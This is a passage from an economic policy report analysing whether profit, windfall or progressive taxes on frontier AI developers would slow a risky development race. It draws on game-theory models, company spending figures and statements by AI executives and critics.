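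Both developers would do better by pacing, but they may still race. A developer that slows down alone gives up the growth from its own capability while its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing remains a stable outcome until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 15% in the example before the tax and 7.5% after it. With a hazard of 4%, the tax makes lasting restraint possible when it wasn't before, but the developers could still race if each expected the other to. Pacing would hold because each developer knew its rival would respond to any acceleration by racing from then on.

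To rule out a stable race as well, the tax would have to be so steep that a 1% rise in pre-tax profit raised after-tax profit by less than about 0.27%. If a developer's pre-tax profit rose from $10 billion to $160 billion under a tax about that steep, its after-tax profit would only double, from $8 billion to $16 billion.

The case for relying on such a tax is also weaker if the developers start well above the safety threshold. They would then have to stop and wait for the threshold to catch up, losing growth and remaining in danger meanwhile. Under the first progressive tax, two evenly matched developers would wait if their models were no more than about 15 months of full-speed work ahead of the threshold, which would mean a pause of up to about two and a half years. If they were further ahead, they would race despite the tax.

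The other is secrecy. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint breaks down if the delay before release is long enough, because a developer can build a lead before its rival notices. Under the tax that halves growth, pacing can last with a delay of up to three and a half years. A gentler tax, under which 1% of extra profit adds 0.75% after tax, also makes pacing better for both developers, but a delay of only five months would end it. A mild progressive tax would therefore depend heavily on outsiders being able to see what developers are building.

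The tax also works here by making progress less profitable for both developers, and removing only the advantage of being ahead would do less. If α fell to 0.2 and β to 0.1, a lead would be worth much less, but profits would still grow by 10% a year when both raced, and joint racing would still pay better than joint pacing at a hazard of 4%. In Gan's model, by contrast, nearly all of the pressure comes from competition for a fixed prize.

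Most windfall taxes don't have rates that rise steadily with profit. A 50% tax on profits above $40 billion leaves a developer $70 billion of a $100 billion profit and $120 billion of a $200 billion profit, so doubling the profit raises what the developer keeps by 71%. But doubling a profit of $1 trillion raises what it keeps by 96%, close to the 100% under a flat tax. To avoid this in an industry whose profits kept growing, the tax would need several brackets, with rates that kept rising well above the first threshold.

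The effect of an excess profits tax also depends on its threshold. *Excess Profit Taxes*, a policy brief with the same title as the IMF study, contrasts two approaches. Early excess profits taxes usually exempted a fixed return on a company's assets, which resembles the neutral tax that economists favor. The European Union's 2022 levy on fossil fuel companies instead taxed any profit more than 20% above a company's average for 2018 to 2021. An AI developer that had lost money throughout its base years would have no past profit to exempt. If a levy of this kind treated the developer's baseline as zero, it would in effect be a flat tax on the developer's whole profit.

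### If developers have more to lose than taxable profits

A flat tax can still matter if a catastrophe would deprive developers of something that the state doesn't tax. Suppose the people choosing between the fast launch worth $10 billion and the careful one worth $8 billion would pay $1.5 billion to avoid the extra danger to themselves and everyone else. Without the tax, they choose the fast launch because its $2 billion advantage exceeds that amount. A 50% tax shrinks the advantage to $1 billion, so they choose the careful launch.

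Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers took any of society's losses into account. To add this effect to Gan's model, suppose that in a catastrophe each developer's leaders would also lose something untaxed, such as their own lives, that they value as much as the developer's business without the prize. By this report's calculation, a flat 50% tax would then lower the hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 5.75% to 4.5%. The tax would have no effect on the hurdle if the leaders cared only about taxable profit.

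In Tan's model, however, an untaxed loss doesn't help, because holding back doesn't prevent the catastrophe. Developers in the earlier example deployed once the prize reached $12.5 billion. A profit tax that let them deduct the $10 billion cost of deployment would not change that threshold at any rate below 100%.

So the claim that a flat tax changes nothing depends partly on developers' motives and beliefs. It is most convincing for a developer that cares about a catastrophe only because its profits would end, or that believes its own restraint wouldn't make one less likely.

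### Why real taxes are not neutral

The obvious objection is that no real tax works like the textbook one. Devereux says that a tax on rent is neutral only if the state pays out on losses as readily as it collects on profits, while most countries only let companies carry losses forward. By this report's calculation, a 50% profit tax with no refund for losers would reduce each developer's spending in the three-developer contest from $200 million to about $138 million. The missing refund would matter less to Alphabet, which can deduct failed AI projects from its advertising profits, than to a company that only sells AI. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI tokens, also reviews evidence that higher taxes reduce patenting and lead innovative companies to settle elsewhere. These are good reasons to doubt that a profit tax would change nothing, but they don't fully support the claim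 that it would slow dangerous racing, because lower spending on AI need not make developers more careful.

The table sets out what each kind of tax would do to racing under the assumptions above.

| Tax | Effect on racing | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax on profit, with full deductions and refunds for losses | None | The state shares costs and winnings equally |
| Flat tax on profit, with no refunds for losses | Less | Losers bear their whole cost; spending falls by about 31% at a 50% rate |
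| Tax on gross winnings | Less | The prize shrinks but costs don't; spending halves at a 50% rate |
| Temporary profit tax that ends before anyone wins | More | Developers deduct costs at the high rate and keep the whole prize |
| Flat tax on everything a developer earns, when a catastrophe destroys only profits | None | The prize and the survival stake shrink together |
| The same tax, when leaders also fear untaxed losses | Less, or none | Less in Gan's model; none in Tan's if deployment costs are deductible |
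| Tax that the winner can avoid but the runner-up can't | More | The prize grows relative to the survival stake |
| Windfall tax with one threshold | Less, but fading | It works almost like a flat tax once profits far exceed the threshold |
| Tax whose rate keeps rising with profit | Less, if steep enough | Developers can still end up racing if each expects the other to |

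## The case that developers race for power, prestige and belief rather than profit

A tax on profits can reduce only the financial reward for winning the race. Winning might also bring control over a decisive technology or a place in history, which the state can't tax. If the leaders of frontier developers care mostly about these other rewards, even a well-designed tax might not slow them down.

It is hard to know what these leaders want. Some of the best evidence comes from years of private emails made public through Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, the company he co-founded in 2015, of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The emails are more revealing than interviews or essays, but OpenAI chose some of them for publication, and each side wanted to make the other look greedy or hungry for power.

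### Control over the technology

On paper, OpenAI was not founded to make anyone rich. PC Gamer quotes a founding document stating that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money, and they fell out over who would control it. Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during Musk's lawsuit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also had doubts about Sam Altman, now the chief executive. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that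 they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation, and how it connected to his "political goals".

OpenAI's lawyer told jurors in April 2026 that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during the negotiations (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The co-founders still rejected Musk's terms, and Musk left. Both sides seem to have cared enough about control to give up something valuable for it.

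Still, a majority stake brings most of the profits as well as most of the votes, so these events don't show that anyone wanted control instead of money. A profit tax would make the stake less valuable without changing its votes. Senator Sanders's stock tax could also weaken the founders' control, by having a public fund own half of a company and vote its shares.

### Getting there first

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 message in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". According to Fortune (2026), Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who supposedly called him a "specieist", meaning someone biased in favor of humans. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern was beating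 Google. Although they were opponents in court, both sides described a rivalry with Google that was about more than money.

The rivalry has since spread to other companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that both companies focused more on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). But a company racing for profit will also focus on beating its rivals, so his account is weak evidence of what they hope to gain. A desire for prestige is even harder to document, since few people write that they want to be famous.

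### Being the safer winner

A leader may also believe the world will be safer if the right company wins. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 partly out of concern that it was putting commercialization and speed ahead of safety, according to ArcaMax. He then co-founded Anthropic, which added another competitor to the race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why this might still have reduced the danger. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and they have to match its good practices if they want to hire the same people. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He acknowledges that Anthropic's example has more influence when the company leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead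 for its mission.

A tax would do little to slow a leader who sincerely believed their own AI was more trustworthy than a rival's. In Tan's model, a developer that trusts its own AI even slightly more than its rival's may deploy first when the prize is almost nothing.

Critics doubt that Anthropic deserves such trust. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares went on sale, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also says that the company uses safety branding to attract investors and staff and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Signatories include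 the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Not every signatory is disinterested, since a few, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, have run or helped to found other AI companies.

Anthropic had already answered similar charges after Coxon resigned, when a spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The 2026 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, supports the comparison with rivals. It ranked Anthropic first of nine developers, with a grade of C+, and gave xAI an F, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the statement against Anthropic, which is consistent with the ranking because a company can be safer than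 its rivals and still be unsafe.

The usual defense of weaker pledges is that a company that holds back alone will fall behind without reducing the overall risk by much. AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* warns that this reasoning creates a vicious cycle, because looser commitments speed up development and so encourage others to loosen theirs. Gan's model also gives some reason to doubt the defense. If one of three developers cut its research to the level that would be best for all three, its rivals would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is large, though only about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. The result assumes that all three developers are equally careful, which a company that thinks it is the safest wouldn't accept.

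If the signatories are right that Anthropic's reputation for safety serves its commercial ambitions, a profit tax might influence the company more than its leaders' stated motives suggest.

### Belief in the benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. To someone who expects this, each month of delay means more deaths, no matter who makes the profits.

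Gan's model can represent this belief as a higher discount rate, which measures what a developer loses by arriving later. If leaders felt that each month of delay lost them an extra 0.25% of everything at stake, the hurdle for racing developers would rise from 8.25% to 9%, by this report's calculation. A profit tax would not remove the added 0.75 points.

Belief in the benefits also makes people less willing to slow down together. In this example, the threshold for justifying a delay shared by all three developers would double, from 0.25% to 0.5% a month. Yet the same essay calls for slower development and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Evidently, a leader can have strong hopes for AI and still favor slowing down.

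### What the calls for a slower pace reveal

Amodei published that essay on September 12, 2026. By that evening, Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis had endorsed its general direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Even companies that cared only about profit could want a joint slowdown, so their leaders' willingness to earn it more slowly is weaker evidence against a profit motive than it seems. In Gan's model, developers accept a delay far more readily when all of them wait together. Amodei similarly argues that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

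Others suspected that the companies were acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their calls would look like a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A joint slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead, but that doesn't explain why Altman agreed, since by Karpf's account his company was behind. Berkowitz's explanation is that the companies hoped to avoid a harsher crackdown by Congress.

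The companies' later actions are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Both steps may have disadvantaged the companies, but neither required a company to develop its models more slowly. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan points out that the accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

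None of this evidence distinguishes a desire for profit from a desire for power, because either would make a company reluctant to slow down alone. But Amodei's own account gives money a large role. The September essay says that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and, according to Quartz, a January essay called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". If that is right, a tax would address at least part of the problem.

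### How a tax can reach a developer that puts winning first

Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, model teams that want to win more than they want profit. Such a team chooses the investment that gives it the best chance of winning, as long as it expects to break even.

A team's chance of winning in this model is

ax/(b + x + y)

where x is its own investment and y is its rival's. The ceiling a is the best chance the team could have however much it spent, and b measures how hard the research is. Each unit of investment costs c, and the prize is worth 1.

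The following figures are this report's own. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 1 and c = 0.1, and the rival stays out. A team that wants profit invests 2 units, which costs 0.2, gives it a 60% chance of winning and earns it an average profit of 0.4. Investing more would improve its chances, but the added cost would exceed the added expected winnings. A zealot keeps investing until its spending equals its expected winnings, at 8 units. It then has an 80% chance of winning and breaks even on average.

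In general, the zealot invests a/c − b, and the profit-seeker invests √(ab/c) − b. A tax on the prize at rate t replaces a with (1 − t)a in both formulas. At a 50% rate, the zealot cuts its investment from 8 units to 3.5, and the profit-seeker cuts from 2 to about 1.1. The zealot makes the larger cut, even though it doesn't care about profit, because it was already spending as much as it could without expecting a loss.

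The effect also appears when a zealot and a profit-seeker compete. Suppose the profit-seeker has the same technology as before, but the zealot's is weaker, with a ceiling of 0.6 instead of 0.9.

| | No tax | 50% tax on the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-seeker's investment | 2 | 1 |
| Zealot's investment | 3 | 1 |
| Profit-seeker's chance of winning | 30% | 30% |
| Zealot's chance of winning | 30% | 20% |
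| Chance that neither wins | 40% | 50% |

Without the tax, the zealot makes up for its weaker technology by spending more. With the tax, it can no longer afford to, and the profit-seeker becomes the more likely winner. That helps if the zealot is the more reckless of the two, but if the zealot really is safer, the tax favors the wrong company.

Influencing the most zealous developer may matter more than restraining all the others. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models rivals whose race would threaten all of them if it passed some unknown limit. In equilibrium they all behave equally dangerously, even if some value winning more than others, and the most reckless rival alone determines how much danger the group can settle on. A tax that changed the incentives of every developer except the most reckless one would therefore not change the possible outcomes.

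The kind of tax matters as much for zealots as it does for developers that seek profit. A profit tax with full deductions and refunds for losses wouldn't restrain a zealot, because a plan that breaks even before such a tax also breaks even after it. The single zealot in the first example would still invest 8 units. With deductions but no refunds, a 50% profit tax would reduce its investment to about 6.4 units, compared with 3.5 under a tax on the prize.

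Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing the winner at a rate that depends on how safe its AGI is, from a low rate for the safest to as much as 100% for the most dangerous. In the first example, nobody would enter the race if they expected a rate above about 89%. Naudé and Dimitri would combine the tax with government purchases of safer AI, to steer research as well as discourage it. But teams in their model don't choose how safe to make their AI, so the model shows that the tax would reduce investment, but not that teams would take more care to earn a lower rate. A government also couldn't collect the tax if a catastrophe destroyed that government, so the threat of the tax works best against dangers that show up in testing.

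### When part of the prize is untaxed

The result in Gan's model is less encouraging, because the developers already have their computing power and don't need to pay for it out of the prize.

In the model, the prize is worth three times B, the value of a developer's business without winning. Suppose that half of the prize is money and the other half is power or prestige, worth 1.5B to the developer's leaders. This split and the results that follow from it are this report's own extension of the model.

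If half the prize is money, a two-thirds tax on the winner's money reduces that half from 1.5B to 0.5B and leaves the whole prize worth 2B. The prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain or lose falls from 50% to 40%, and the hurdle falls from 8.25% to 6.75% a month. Gan reports a research share of 25% and a 66% risk of catastrophe at almost the same hurdle. The tax therefore cuts the risk by about 9 percentage points, compared with 26 if the prize were all money.

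Now suppose the state takes two thirds of all the money developers make, including what they would earn without winning. The prize is again worth 2B, but each developer's ordinary business has shrunk to a third of B. The prize now makes up two thirds of the total, as it did when the winner could avoid the tax, so the hurdle again rises to 10.75% and the risk to 81%. The tax speeds up the race because it removes much of what the leaders would lose in a catastrophe while leaving them a lot to win.

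The table shows how the hurdle depends on the share of the prize that the state can't tax. Without a tax, the hurdle is 8.25% in every case.

| Untaxed share of the prize | Hurdle with a two-thirds tax on the winner's money alone | Hurdle with a two-thirds tax on all money |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 8.25% |
| A quarter | 5.75% | 9.75% |
| Half | 6.75% | 10.75% |
| All | 8.25% | 12% |

A broad tax doesn't always make zealots more dangerous. If leaders also feared for their own lives, as in the earlier example, half of the prize and half of everything else they had to lose would be untaxed. The tax on all money would then leave the hurdle unchanged at 5.75%. It would slow the race only if money made up a larger share of the prize than of everything else the leaders had to lose.

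A windfall tax falls only on the winner's money, so it never raises the hurdle. The case for preferring it to a flat tax therefore holds even if money is only part of developers' motive.

### Why ideals still need capital

The best reply to the argument that developers race out of belief is that nobody can fund frontier AI on conviction alone. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI says it realized in early 2017 that computing power would cost billions. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk told the company in an email that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Whatever its founders' motives, they had to offer investors a return to raise that much.

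Anthropic also turned to investors, raising more than $81 billion in a November 2026 share sale that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. It sold a little over 5% of the company. If a tax halved the company's value to investors, it would have to sell nearly 11% to raise the same amount. Leaders who wanted power above all could still raise the money, but they would have to give up more control to do so, and some might choose to spend less.

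Developers also pay their staff partly in shares, which would lose value if the tax led investors to expect lower profits. A company would then have to hand out more shares or accept that some people would leave. The tax would matter less to an engineer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, because it would reduce both offers, than to one considering another industry or an untaxed company abroad. Some people would also stay for less pay. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices.

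The need for capital limits a zealot's spending only if investors want their money back. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, a 50% tax on the prize cut the lone zealot's investment from 8 units to 3.5. A backer willing to lose 40% of the prize's value would restore the investment to 8 units. Few individuals could afford that in an industry where one company can raise $81 billion in a single share sale, but a parent company with large profits from other businesses might.

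## The case that large technology firms would invest anyway to protect what they have

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft make large profits from older businesses, and a rival with better AI could take some of them. For example, someone who asks an AI assistant to find a hotel does not see the advertisements on Google's results page. If these companies invest in AI mainly to avoid such losses, they would still have most of their reason to invest if AI profits were taxed.

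### What an established company stands to lose

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product than a newcomer does, because the product replaces profits the monopolist already earns. Suppose a search company makes $40 billion a year, and an AI assistant would replace search and make $60 billion. If no rival could build the assistant, the search company would gain only $20 billion by building it. A newcomer that built it would gain the full $60 billion.

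Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that the threat of a rival can reverse this. If a newcomer will build the assistant unless the search company does so first, the search company loses its $40 billion by waiting. Being first is now worth $60 billion to it, of which $20 billion is new profit and $40 billion is profit saved. The newcomer might expect less, since it would have to compete with what remained of the search company, so the search company may be willing to spend more. This reasoning is strongest when extra spending reliably secures first place. When the outcome is uncertain, the search company keeps earning from search until someone builds the assistant, which gives it some reason to move more slowly.

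Now suppose AI improves search instead of replacing it. If the company wins, it keeps its $40 billion of search profit and adds $20 billion from new AI products. Ignoring existing taxes, a 50% tax on AI profits alone would take $10 billion, reducing the prize from $60 billion to $50 billion, or by only 17%. The same tax would halve the prize for a company that sells nothing but AI. In general, the prize falls by the tax rate times the share of the prize that counts as AI profit.

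A 50% tax on all corporate profits would cut the value of winning to $30 billion. This could slow the race much more, depending largely on whether companies can deduct what they spend. The table shows how much each of three such companies would spend in the basic contest described earlier. The figures are this report's own, and the last column assumes that the state refunds half of every loss.

| What the 50% tax covers | Value of winning | Spending per company, no deductions | Spending per company, full deductions |
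|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 billion | $13.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| AI profits only | $50 billion | $11.1 billion | $22.2 billion |
| All profits | $30 billion | $6.7 billion | $13.3 billion |

With full deductions, the tax that covers only AI profits raises spending by two thirds, because the state pays half the cost of the AI work but takes nothing from the search profits that the work protects. Few real taxes refund losses, but a company with other AI profits could deduct its losses from those and get much of the same benefit. A tax meant to slow these companies down could therefore subsidize their spending to protect existing profits.

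Gan's model of three racing developers raises a similar worry even without deductions. If each developer has $60 billion that depends on the outcome, as above, and another $20 billion that it would keep regardless, the hurdle for accepting a month's delay is 8.25% before tax. By this report's calculation, the tax on AI profits alone would lower it to about 7.6%, compared with 5.75% if the whole $60 billion counted as AI profit. The risk of catastrophe would stay between 66% and 75%. A 50% tax on all profits would again leave the hurdle at 8.25%.

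### What the companies spend and how they explain it

Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lived assets, which for these companies mostly means data centers and the chips inside them. In 2025, Alphabet's capital spending was $91.4 billion (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026) and Meta's was $72.2 billion (Gerut, 2026). Each plans to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. An S&P Global analyst cited in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts total spending on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expects $1.2 trillion in 2027.

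The spending has used up most of the companies' free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital spending. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year ending in September 2025 to $62 billion in the year ending in September 2026. The table shows capital spending and free cash flow in billions of dollars. The companies define these terms slightly differently.

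| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Spending, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |

The credit rating agency S&P expects these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow as a group in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until about 2029, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the autumn results.

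Executives have explained why they would rather build too much than too little. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that the company could use any extra computers elsewhere in its business (Alphabet, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). Mark Zuckerberg made the same case for Meta in October 2025. He said the company would be ready if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came early. If it came late, Meta could use the spare capacity to improve its existing apps and advertising, and at worst would slow its building for a while (Meta, *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025).

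A tax on AI profits would not affect this fallback, because the surplus computers would be earning money from advertising. That supports the view that large companies would keep building. But neither Zuckerberg nor Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the purpose was to protect existing profits. In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg worried that building too slowly would leave Meta "out of position" on the technology that would allow the most new products, Fortune (2025) reported. Jassy said in October 2026 that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and that Amazon's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in revenue within five to ten years. Both men were describing new profits, which a tax would reduce. However, executives asking investors for patience have good reason to talk about opportunities and not to mention threats.

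### How much of the spending is defensive

Paying customers use much of the new capacity. Amazon invested $78.7 billion between July and September, $51.1 billion of it in its cloud division, AWS. According to 王, revenue in the same quarter grew 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and 103% at Google Cloud. Microsoft had $677 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

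These companies would presumably build data centers for paying customers whether or not AI threatened their older businesses. This spending is also partly defensive, since Jassy says customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's ordinary cloud services. If they took their AI work to a competitor, they might move some of their ordinary work too. But most of the growth looks like new business, so a tax on AI profits would reduce more than a sixth of the reward.

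Such a tax could also indirectly reduce spending by cloud companies. Frontier developers are among the biggest buyers of computing power, and Alphabet told investors in February 2026 that the leading ones use its chips. If a tax led these developers to raise and spend less money, they would buy less computing power from cloud companies, which would then have less reason to build more capacity.

Meta is a better example of defensive investment because it doesn't yet have a large cloud business. In July 2026, Zuckerberg said that a substantial amount of Meta's computing power went into training models that would make it a leading AI laboratory. The rest went to several uses, including improving recommendations and advertising in its existing apps, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The company credited its newer AI systems with raising ad clicks on Facebook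 by 8.3%, a gain to which a tax on sales of AI products would not apply.

But a company that wants to protect its existing business may not need to finish first. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors on the same call that its AI products should be valuable to its 3.6 billion users "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". She added that being on the frontier would open up new markets. If she is right, a tax on AI profits would fall mainly on the part of the reward that depends on being among the first. Meta might build as many data centers as before and still feel less pressure to skip a month of testing.

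Google may be less able to wait, since people can switch from its search engine to a rival's assistant in seconds. Its search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes an investor who mentioned fears of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Search still brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, a record for that time of year, so the threat may have slowed growth, but revenue is still rising. A single weak quarter can't show whether rivals' assistants caused the slowdown.

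### What investors' complaints have changed

Alphabet did not cut its spending plans when its share price fell in 2026, which may suggest that these companies do not invest only for the returns that shareholders want. Its shares fell by 7% in July after it reported its first negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company and raised its spending plan for the third time that year, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). In October they fell by almost 13% in the company's worst day ever, erasing $500 billion of market value. Alphabet kept its plan for 2026 and said it would spend significantly more in 2027.

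Meta's investors "flinched," as Gerut put it, when the company raised its own spending plan in April, and in October Meta raised the bottom of the range again. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion that month, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

The companies have changed how they pay for their investments. Alphabet bought back none of its own shares for at least two quarters. In June it announced sales of new shares that it expected to raise about $85 billion in total, according to Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that between July and September the company's capital spending was 121% of its operating cash flow, and that it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. Meta moved money from its virtual reality business to AI and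 brought in the investment company BlackRock as a partner for a data center in Texas.

All this suggests that a shortage of cash alone wouldn't stop these companies soon, but it is weaker evidence about how they would respond to a tax. Investors ordered more of Alphabet's new shares than the company first meant to sell, so many of them evidently still expected the spending to pay off. Alphabet also faced pressure to keep up with its rivals. According to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, analysts asked Pichai in July why the next Gemini model was late and whether Google had given up the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors who complain about this year's cash flow may still want the company to win. Unlike a bad day on the stock market, a permanent tax would reduce what they could expect to gain from winning.

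### Which profits count as AI profits

A tax on AI profits would also have to define them, and the large companies' accounts don't include a definition. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2026 that its new computing capacity would support Google DeepMind's models, improve search and advertising, and serve cloud customers. The same Gemini model may answer a paying customer's question and help choose an advertisement. There is no obvious way to work out how much of the advertising profit came from the model.

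Meta's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 show how much a company's AI profit could vary with the definition. A narrow definition might cover only sales of AI subscriptions and access to its models. These were part of a category that brought in $1 billion, less than 2% of revenue, and much of that came from business messaging. A broader definition might include advertising that passes through Meta's automated AI tools, which brings in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, nearly a third of its ad revenue. Meta also uses AI to decide which ads people see, so the broadest definition would cover almost all of its profit.

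Investments in other companies also complicate a tax on AI profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet made $112 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 69% of it from the rising value of its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. In the next quarter, Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its investments. If the tax counted these swings, Alphabet's bill would depend more on other companies' share prices than on the work of Google's researchers, but excluding them would leave out one of the main ways Alphabet profits from the race.

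The definition of AI profits determines how much the tax weakens the incentive to win. In the earlier example, a 50% tax on AI profits reduced the value of winning by only 17% because it did not apply to the company's $40 billion of search profit. If an AI assistant had replaced search, the whole $60 billion would have counted as AI profit, and the tax would have halved the value of winning. The company would therefore want its assistant classified as a search engine for tax purposes.

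Companies could also move profits between divisions without changing any products. Suppose a parent company pays 50% tax on its AI division's profits and 21% on its search division's, and the search division pays the AI division $10 billion a year to use its models. If the parent cut that price to $4 billion, $6 billion of profit would move to the search division, and the company would save $1.74 billion in tax. Assigning more of the cost of shared data centers to the AI division would have a similar effect. Google sells access to Gemini, so tax officials could compare the internal price with what outside customers pay for the same model. They would find it harder to judge the price of a specialized model that runs only inside Google's search engine.

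OpenAI and Anthropic have no large search or advertising business they could move profits into, so the tax would fall more heavily on them than on Alphabet. This could give established companies an advantage without slowing the race. Outside investors in OpenAI and Anthropic would have to weigh that disadvantage as well as the tax itself.

A tax on a company's entire profit would remove the reason to shift profits between divisions. But these companies already use tax breaks to reduce what they owe. If they could deduct their AI spending in full, the contest above suggests that a higher rate wouldn't reduce that spending. To halve it, the tax would have to cover all profits and deny deductions for AI. Officials would then have to decide which chips, buildings and engineers were for AI, and companies would have a strong incentive to classify them as part of another business, such as search.

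## The case that governments would make up the difference

A government that wants its own developers to win the race could tax their profits and then return the money as tax breaks, contracts or cheap loans, leaving them with about as much to spend as before. The United States already supports its AI industry in most of these ways, so critics argue that the tax would slow developers only if the government wanted them to slow down.

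### How much support would cancel a tax

In the earlier example, the zealot spends until it only just breaks even, and a 50% tax on the prize cut its investment from 8 units to 3.5. Going back to 8 units would cost it 80% of the prize's untaxed value, for an 80% chance of keeping half the prize, which is worth only 40%. A grant for the other 40% would restore its investment in full. The government could afford this, because its 80% chance of collecting half the prize is also worth 40%.

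A fixed grant would have less effect on a developer that wants profit. That developer would keep the money and still invest only 1.1 units, because the grant wouldn't make further investment more rewarding. To speed the developer up, the government would have to pay a share of its costs. The table gives this report's own calculations. Net revenue is what the government can expect to collect minus what it pays out, as a share of the prize.

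| Policy | Zealot's investment | Profit-seeker's investment | Net revenue from zealot | Net revenue from profit-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% tax on the prize | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Same tax, plus a fixed grant of 0.4 | 8 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Same tax, with the state paying half of all costs | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |

Paying half of a profit-seeker's costs would reduce the government's net revenue only from 0.24 to 0.20, because a developer that invests more is also more likely to win and owe the tax. A government that wanted speed could therefore restore it at little cost. If the developer were a zealot, the government would have to give up everything the tax raised to do the same.

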